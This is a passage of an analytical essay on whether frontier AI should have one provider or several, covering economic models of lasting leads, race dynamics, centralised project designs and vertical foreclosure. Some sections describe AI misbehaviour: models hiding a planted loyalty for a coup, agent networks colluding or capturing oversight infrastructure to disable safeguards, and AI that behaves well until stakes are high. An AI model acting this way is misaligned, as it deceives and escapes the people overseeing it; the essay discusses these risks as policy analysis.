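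Goldstein and Salib doubt that this loop is strong. Each additional user's data adds less than the last, and weighting users' approval too heavily can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o flattered people excessively. More importantly, developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. Developers need good problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, but hardly any user data.

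This seems a good answer to the argument about network effects, but it helps less with the argument about costs, since someone has to pay for the environments however few customers there are. Goldstein and Salib also accept that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. A company with a million such users would have data that a newcomer could not easily get from a virtual environment.

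Their last point is that AI products differ. One customer prefers Claude's manner, another finds ChatGPT better at mathematics, and some pay for both, so no single firm can satisfy the whole market even if its average cost is lowest. Narechania accepts that such differences can sustain several competitors. But this point is somewhat at odds with the argument about fast followers, because a cheap follower restrains the leader's prices less when customers care more about the differences between products. If customers hardly care, the follower restrains prices very well, but it becomes harder for any firm to recover the cost of training.

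The industry's history so far supports Goldstein and Salib. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It had more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

### When a lead feeds itself

Followers caught up in those years, when people did nearly all the research. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help, might change that, and investors are already betting on it. According to The Next Web, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, admitted that AI revenues do not sustain the industry's capital spending, and he considers recursive self-improvement increasingly central to the case for investing.

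The fear is that better AI makes research faster, faster research produces better AI, and whoever is ahead at the start gains distance with every round. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, works out when such a lead would last. The model compares two rival economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once its effects have faded, the gaps change as follows:

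- **Quality:** dx/dt = ax + βz
- **Use:** dz/dt = ρx + bz − τ(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- **Hardware:** dh/dt = ch + μy, where y is the gap in income per person

The numbers a, b and c are the rates at which each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, because knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. At −0.14, for example, it halves about every five years. The Greek letters link the gaps to each other. Using AI widely yields lessons that improve it (β), better AI spreads further (ρ), and a richer economy buys more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware limits use (τ), in which case h replaces z in the equation for quality. Sytsma also varies how quickly investment responds to higher productivity, but this mostly affects how fast the gap grows.

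If a is positive, a lead in quality increases itself and the economies never converge. Sytsma identifies this case with an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also last when a is negative. With plenty of hardware, the leader pulls away if βρ > ab. If a and b are both −0.2, for example, ab is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but never does if they are both 0.3, because the product is 0.09. Goldstein and Salib's argument about user data is in effect a claim that β is small, at least for learning that comes from customers.

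When hardware is scarce, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of it, and the condition for a lasting lead becomes βμ > a(c + μ). With a and c at −0.2 and β at 0.9, a μ of 0.01 makes the left side 0.009 and the right side 0.038, so the gap closes. If μ is 0.1, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, and the gap grows. Sytsma associates a μ of 0.1 with spending about 10 per cent of national income on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort.

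Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations, with parameters chosen at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. The rest also counted as diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but didn't much change how often the gap closed. With fast investment, the 100-fold gap occurred in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one.

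These shares depend heavily on the assumptions about a. Sytsma let it vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so a lead was self-reinforcing from the start in about 62 per cent of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology ended in such a gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the others. The simulations are therefore good evidence that self-reinforcement would be decisive, but they don't measure how likely it is.

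The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on guesses. Sytsma starts from the recent pace of software progress, about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, and assumes that automated research would make it four times as fast, which adds three times the current pace. Sytsma also assumes that half of this progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation and leaks. Multiplying 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.5. If the leader kept none of the speed-up, the self-reinforcing part would be zero. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it could be very large by then.

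Catching up is probably easier for companies than for economies, because engineers change employers, rival labs rent servers from the same cloud providers, and investors can move money from one company to another in a day. But a failing company is also more likely than a country to sell itself to the leader.

### Using the leader's model to catch up

A follower can also buy the leader's latest model and use it to build its own next one. Suppose the leader is ahead by twelve months of ordinary research, and its newest model makes research four times as fast. If it sells that model to everyone, the follower also works four times as fast, and the twelve-month lead shrinks to three months of calendar time. If the leader instead keeps the model to itself, and the follower has a tool that only doubles its speed, the lead grows by two years of ordinary research every year.

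Some withholding already happens. Developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This delay matters more when models improve quickly. Anthropic's mid-2026 account of its own progress, *When AI builds itself*, reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a customer whose best available model is six months behind the leader's internal one can use it for tasks about a third as long.

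Withholding the best model only works if the other labs near the frontier do it too. If the second-best lab sells a model nearly as good, followers can use that one. Withholding is also expensive, because a company that spends twice what it earns needs customers for its best products. A leader could still earn revenue by selling the model for ordinary work while stopping outsiders from using it to develop AI. Willison (2026) quotes a critic who accuses Anthropic of doing roughly this and proposes that the top lab instead give everyone else its best model and not use it for frontier research itself.

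Even with equal tools, a follower may not keep up if the leader has many more chips. AI research requires experiments, which need computing power. Anthropic expects that if AI systems took over the whole research process, the pace of progress would depend entirely on computing power and on finding more efficient ways to use it. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run far fewer experiments at once.

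### What the labs report about their own research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, a model with very limited release, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

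AI models have produced their most impressive research results when people set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

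Judgement about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's choice was good, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

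Faster coding does not speed up a whole laboratory by the same factor. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the total gain. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and the other 20 per cent stays the same, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its 80 per cent instantly, the whole job would be only five times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of all the new code has already become a bottleneck.

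Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026 it said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had found no significant acceleration in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good results of one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not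 claim the process runs without people.

The two statements may both be true, since AI could help a lab release more versions of a model without changing how fast models improve in the long run. The October report deserves more weight, because it gave measurements and its conclusion is unlikely to excite investors. Outsiders have been sceptical of Anthropic's account for a similar reason. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick sees some marketing in it, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

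Full recursive self-improvement had not arrived by August 2026, and people still chose the research goals, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Other experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off, and CSET warns that new data may not settle the matter because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over.

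For competition, the difference between labs matters more than how much any one of them has sped up. If AI makes every lab's research three times as fast, the leader gains nothing on the others. Anthropic's figures suggest a larger gain than Google DeepMind reported in October, and if that difference were real and lasted for years, Anthropic would pull away. But Anthropic asked its staff how much they produced, while Google DeepMind tracked how capable its models were, so the results could easily differ even if both labs are moving at the same speed.

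## Would one provider be safer than several?

Advocates of a single provider point out that it would have nobody to race. Developers that fear falling behind may test less and release sooner, even if all of them would rather go slowly. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics. But a single provider may have fewer outsiders looking for its mistakes, and it may attract more determined thieves.

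### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

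A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. µ measures how much skill counts. If µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth s, because the team's AI works only with that probability, so the team gains 0.01 × s. It also adds one percentage point to the chance that its AI causes a disaster. That matters only when it wins, which is half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. A team therefore gains from lowering its safety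 whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams end up with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from cutting corners falls to 0.002, and a team gains by cutting them until s has dropped to 0.2. The risk is then 80 per cent. A team in a crowded race takes more risks because it will probably lose, and its own risk-taking does it no harm if it loses. In general, the teams choose s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if this exceeds 1. Lower hostility can therefore make up for more teams. If e falls to 0.2, all five choose total safety.

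Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster in a fierce race (e = 1, µ = 1) and in a milder one where skill matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 5).

| Whose capability a team knows | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
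|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If its rivals are fully hostile and it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by dropping all precautions. With five teams, the top two are usually closer together than in a race of two, so extra teams raise the risk.

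Adding teams lowers the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks. In the milder race, a team takes risks if its capability is below 1.5 when it has one rival, or below 3 when it has four. A team below the threshold wins 9 per cent of two-team races and 7.8 per cent of five-team races. When such a team wins, it causes a disaster a third of the time in a two-team race but only a sixth of the time in a five-team race.

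Real AI companies know a good deal about each other from published test results, but they also keep some of their strongest models private. Ignorance about rivals looks safer in the table, but that may not hold in a race that lasts for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. It also cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed.

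Two firms don't always race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that face the same risk of disaster. In the model, evenly matched firms both pause if their AI is only somewhat more capable than is safe, but they race if it is far beyond that point. A gap between rivals may also be dangerous. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind their opponent in a simplified AI race chose the unsafe option more often. With more providers, more of them are behind at any moment, but a game is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect.

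The race model cannot show how safe a single provider would be, because in the model a team with no rivals has no reason to skip precautions, so it would choose total safety, which always works. Real companies also skip precautions to save money or because they underestimate the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates competition between firms from other causes of haste, including impatience for the benefits, which a monopoly could feel just as strongly.

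### More developers, more chances

Having more developers creates more chances of a disaster, even if they never race. Suppose each one independently has a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous release. The chance that five developers all avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, so the risk is 9.6 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the phrase "global Russian roulette" for a race in which several powers each accept a risk of losing control.

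This sum leaves out how the number of developers affects the risk each one takes. If racing doubles that risk to 4 per cent, the total for five developers is 18.5 per cent. But a single project that faces less scrutiny might have a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which is slightly worse than five companies at 2 per cent each. A monopolist would have to be almost five times as dangerous as each rival for the five to be safer.

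The total risk also depends on the number of releases. If each model carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the total is 18.3 per cent for one developer that releases ten models and 9.6 per cent for five developers that release one each. But the five developers' risks may not be independent. Models from different companies often share the same flaw, and if all five did, the total could be much closer to 2 per cent than to 9.6.

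A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western project on the grounds that each additional developer is another chance for someone to build a dangerous AI. The commenter thinks attackers have a large advantage over defenders, so a safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one would not help much. A co-author of the note replied that it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible lab might find a reliable way to control advanced AI and share it. It might also prove that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would make every other lab more careful.

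The chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends heavily on which of these two views is correct. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 40 per cent chance of learning to build AI that reliably does what people want. If one dangerous AI is enough for a catastrophe, all five must succeed, and the chance of that is about 1 per cent. If one success is enough, because the other developers copy it or the safe AI protects everyone, the chance is about 92 per cent. A single project has a 40 per cent chance either way.

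The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. The author expected that, at the time and for the next few years, one good lab would help more than one bad lab would hurt, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If that is right, the case for having few developers gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

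### One Western project or several

Forethought takes "Western" to mean American in practice, and counts AGI development as centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Under this definition, five companies that need a regulator's permission for each training run still count as five projects. The LessWrong commenter objected that rules strict enough to stop a race amount to centralisation, since one body then decides who may train what. Strict regulation and a single project may be about equally good at preventing a race, but a regulator that can refuse permission has less power than a project that owns the only AGI.

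Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing within the United States, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could also slow separate companies. Competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, or sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can offset the pressure to cut corners.

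The commenter had seen no such race to the top, saying that labs mostly shared safety research that had no direct use in their products, and that their published safety policies were weak or missing. In a later exchange, the commenter added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. OpenAI did withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that customers can punish faults they notice. But an AI that behaves well in everyday use and betrays people only when the stakes are high would lose no customers until it was too late.

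Forethought's author agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. The author had also become more worried about races and now thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. This seems sensible, since a second project provides a check on the first, while a sixth adds little scrutiny but is another possible source of disaster.

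If merging the American labs and their computing power lengthened the country's lead over China from six months to twelve, the merged project could spend six months on safety and still be as far ahead as before. But China might merge its own labs in response and gain just as much. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could shorten the American lead too. And politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to justify a pause.

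Another commenter thought the greatest benefit of centralisation would be a massive slowdown in progress, which would leave more time for safety research. The history is ambiguous. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the atomic bomb, but hardly anybody in the West had been working on one before. Fusion research slowed after its funding became concentrated on a few large machines, though others in the discussion blamed the magnets and materials of the time. A slow American project would also gain little time for safety if China kept going at full speed.

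Theft of weights could undo any lead. Several projects give thieves several targets, and security depends on the weakest of them. A commenter supposed that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If the attacker instead divides its efforts among three projects, with a 33 per cent chance at each, it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that down to 50 per cent, each of the three would have to reduce the attacker's chance to about 21 per cent.

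One of Forethought's authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected that the American government could give two to five projects the second-highest grade of security, and maybe the highest. Companies probably need this help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that keeping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. But a single project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and could be large enough to have more to protect. For example, a project with 1,000 staff has more people who might leak than three companies with 100 each. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to be better at keeping weights from criminals and smaller states than from China.

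Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought stresses how uncertain it is about this. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and readers who put it much higher could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. It also thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between one project and several.

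### Two designs for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. They include urgent reporting of dangerous capabilities, independent audits, limits on using AI to speed up research, and a division that would prepare for crises with other countries.

The most detailed proposals concern pauses. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could stop a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt.

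A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage, such as starting training, letting the project's own staff use a model for the first time, or giving a model access to more systems. The technical team would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make a watertight case for very advanced models before the project is ready to train them, and concludes that pauses are likely.

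Most of these rules would also work at several companies, and a regulator could require them. The main advantage of a single project is that it can pause without worrying that a rival company will carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A purely American project would have the same problem with a foreign competitor.

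To keep countries out of the race, Forethought's 2026 design for an international project would give those that stop training frontier models cheap access to the project's models, a share in its ownership, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the eight other founding countries would have 15 per cent between them. Together they would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed to deploy a model or adopt a safety policy. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

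To get far enough ahead to be able to pause, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI closer to gain more time for safety work when it arrives, which would not be worth it if the leaders then refused to pause.

The monopoly might not last either. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled the project, faced competition from national systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, according to Forethought's history of it. Forethought wants only a short monopoly, but rivals have often caught up with leading AI models within months.

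The design's author has become less sure of it, according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same text. The author now thinks it more likely that AI which improves its own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people intend. Both would weaken the case for replacing competing companies with a monopoly.

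A narrower monopoly might keep some of the benefits. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate the two. Forethought's 2024 note suggests a project limited to pre-training and safety testing. The project would share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers.

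### Shareholders instead of a treaty

Bostrom's open global investment model would give other countries a stake in AGI through shareholders worldwide. Shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A foreign government that owns part of an American AGI company shares in the company's profits, so it has somewhat less reason to race against the company. Bostrom accepts that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

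A single leading company could pause at a dangerous moment to test its safeguards. With several companies, one might refuse to develop a harmful product and another might develop it anyway. Bostrom thinks the choice depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it is much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, close coordination may matter more.

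Wide shareholding could also make several companies safer without reducing their number. An investor who owns shares in five AGI companies loses little when one of them beats another. In the race model, this would lower the hostility between teams, and five teams at low hostility can be safer than two at high hostility. But managers whose pay and reputation depend on winning might still hurry.

Bostrom also expects AI to advance too fast for ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside a company or meet its leaders regularly. This would probably be easier with one or two companies than with ten. Bostrom thinks secrets would be much harder to keep in an international project with staff from all over the world.

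### When many agents add up to one AGI

All these designs assume that a developer builds AGI as a single system, which it can test before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of many less capable agents (AI programs that carry out tasks and use tools). To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, and then write the summary itself, even though none of the four could do the whole job alone. A large enough network of such agents might be able to do nearly everything a person can, and it could be cheaper than using one very powerful model for every task.

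Limiting the number of frontier developers might not prevent this, because the capability would come from how the agents work together. Tests of individual models could also miss it, and there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

The dangers differ from those of a single system. Agents may collude without anyone telling them to. Pricing algorithms, for example, can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. A mistake may spread from one agent to thousands of others within seconds. If harm results from many small decisions by different companies' agents, it may be impossible to say who is responsible. A group of agents could also gain enough money and computing power to resist attempts to stop it.

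Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. First, agents would trade in a controlled market that limits their access to the outside world, halts automatically when activity surges, and requires every agent to have a verified legal owner. Second, each agent would have to pass safety tests before entering. Third, human and automated overseers would watch for dangerous patterns. Fourth, outside regulation would add liability and insurance.

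Tomašev and colleagues think such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can monitor messages between agents more easily than they can read one system's internal reasoning. This is plausible only if the agents stay inside the market. Much of their value comes from acting in the outside world, and each connection to it is a possible way out. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so competition could favour the unsafe ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. This is another race to the top, and it raises the same doubt about whether customers can tell what they are paying for.

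With several providers, no company would see the whole network unless the providers shared their records. A single operator could watch every agent and stop them all at once. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone, including the agents themselves, who captured the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

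## Do rival providers limit each other's power?

The owner of the only advanced AI would have power over everyone who depended on it, even if the AI were perfectly safe. A rival reduces this power mainly by letting people switch providers, which works better against some abuses than others.

### What a dominant provider could do

A provider without rivals can raise its price until customers would rather do without AI. If another company sells an equally good service for $10 a month, and switching would cost the customer the equivalent of $3 a month, the first provider can charge at most about $13.

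A provider can also refuse to serve a customer, or give it slower answers and fewer features. A rival can take that customer on, but only if the customer notices the problem. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) lists innocent explanations, such as a capacity shortage, that would have looked the same from outside. Besanson suggests that auditors send identical requests through a provider's app and its API for several months and compare the results.

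Providers may favour their own products too. An AI assistant could send people who want a holiday to its owner's travel site, even when another site is cheaper. A rival assistant that finds the better deal can win those users if they compare the two. Besanson thinks competition and pressure from regulators have limited such favouritism at Microsoft. The company had favoured OpenAI's models, but began adding Claude to its Copilot products in September 2025. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026. But Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, which gives it another reason to promote Claude.

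If most people got their news from one assistant, its owner could slant the answers before an election or leave out a scandal. A competing assistant would let people check those answers. This protection is probably weak, because few people ask two assistants the same question, models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a slant that users like may attract customers.

### Could a provider help someone seize power?

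Anyone who tries to overthrow a government needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove much of this protection against coups. The head of an AI company, or a president who controlled one, could train the AI to obey one person even when the orders were illegal. Someone inside the company could hide a loyalty in models that armies and ministries then installed, and it might not be discovered until the coup. Or a small group could keep for itself a model much better at hacking and military planning than anything its opponents had.

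Rival providers help most against a group that keeps the best model for itself. If the defenders have a model of similar ability, they can use it to find and close the security holes that the group could exploit. Rivals also help against hidden loyalties in a model, because defenders can use another company's model to test a suspicious one. A government that buys equal amounts from four suppliers exposes only a quarter of its systems to a plotter inside any one supplier. Rivals help much less if the plotter is already the head of government and can order every supplier to remove its restrictions.

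A sole AI provider would be a worry even if nobody planned a coup. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. On this account, everyone who relied on a single, all-powerful AI project would be similarly unfree, however well its leaders behaved. The leaders might also start to behave badly. People with roughly equal power depend on one another, which gives them reasons to keep promises and listen to criticism. Leaders who no longer needed anyone would lose those reasons, and the job would attract people who wanted power for its own sake.

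Forethought has doubts about a single Western project because of these dangers, but three companies would still hold a great deal of power between them, and they might collude. More projects also give more people the chance to attempt a takeover, although each project has a smaller lead to exploit. Forethought's narrower option, in which one project trains the models and private companies compete to sell them, would spread power even less, because the project could cut off every company at once.

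### When a supplier competes with its customers

Vertical foreclosure happens when a company supplies something its competitors need and uses that position to disadvantage them. A railway that also owns a coal mine, for example, could charge rival mines more to carry their coal. AI providers have similar opportunities because they sell both access to their models and their own applications. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on Claude competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

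Many young companies are in this position. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, had built their business around AI from the beginning. Nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models.

In mid-2025, Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, a popular coding assistant, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a business that was joining a rival. Other companies also sold models that could write code, which limited the damage to Windsurf. But rivalry also led to the cut-off. A provider with no competitors would have had no reason to worry about a rival getting its model through a subsidiary, although it might still have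 wanted to protect its own coding assistant.

In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler raised a similar worry about SpaceX, which owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and was planning to buy Cursor. Cursor was the leading independent AI coding company and let users choose among many providers' models. Under one owner, xAI would have a reason to give Cursor better access to Grok than other coding tools get. Cursor would have a reason to steer its users towards Grok, and other model companies would then lose a route to their customers. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, 2026). Few programmers will now think of the tool as neutral, though the new name does not show that it treats other companies' models worse. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law to stop model providers from discriminating against customers they compete with.

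### When does foreclosure pay?

Besanson's paper contains a formal model of this conflict. In the model, one provider sells access to its AI and also runs its own application. Several rival applications depend on that access, and customers choose among all the applications.

The provider first sets the price of access and two levels of quality, one for its own application and one for its rivals'. Quality includes speed, reliability and how much text the AI can take in at once. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. The provider and any rivals that enter then choose how much effort to put into their own software and what to charge, and customers pick an application.

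The quality that customers experience is Q = αq + (1 − α)e, where q is the quality of access, e is the developer's own effort, and α is the weight of access. Poor access lowers Q directly and also discourages effort. A developer whose product is slow will win few customers however good the rest of the software is, so improving the software brings in less money.

Giving rivals poor access costs the provider revenue, because fewer of them will pay for it. But some of the rivals' customers will move to the provider's own application. The provider gives rivals worse access than its own application gets if

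α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

Here m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality that rivals get, and η is the percentage by which ρ rises when q rises by 1 per cent. The left side measures what the provider gains by favouring its own application, and the right side measures the access revenue it puts at risk.

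Suppose α is 0.75, the provider's application has 40 per cent of the market and each rival has 10 per cent. The margin in the model is 1/(1 − S), or 1.67, so the left side is 0.35. If p is 0.15 and both ρ and η are 0.5, the provider earns most by giving its rivals a quality of 0.17. The right side is then 0.22, so foreclosure is profitable. If rivals respond four times as strongly to quality, so that η is 2, and market shares stay the same, the provider earns most by giving them a quality of 0.36. The right side rises to 0.41, and foreclosure is no longer profitable.

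A provider that earns most of its money by selling access therefore has less reason to abuse its customers. Besanson estimates that Anthropic gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses and developers, and concludes that it would gain little by giving worse access to companies competing with its consumer chat app. OpenAI has more to gain, since ChatGPT subscriptions bring in about 66 per cent of its revenue. Coding is an exception for Anthropic, because Claude Code has 54 per cent of the market for AI programming tools and competes with products that run on Claude. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic had favoured Claude Code over those products. These comparisons are rough because Besanson chose many of the model's inputs by judgement.

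A provider may also offer excellent access until other companies have built their products around it, and then let the quality fall. Suppose a start-up could earn $100,000 a year with another supplier, but moving would cost it $30,000. The start-up has no financial reason to leave until the provider's service gets so bad that it earns less than $70,000. If moving were free, it would have a reason to leave as soon as it earned less than $100,000.

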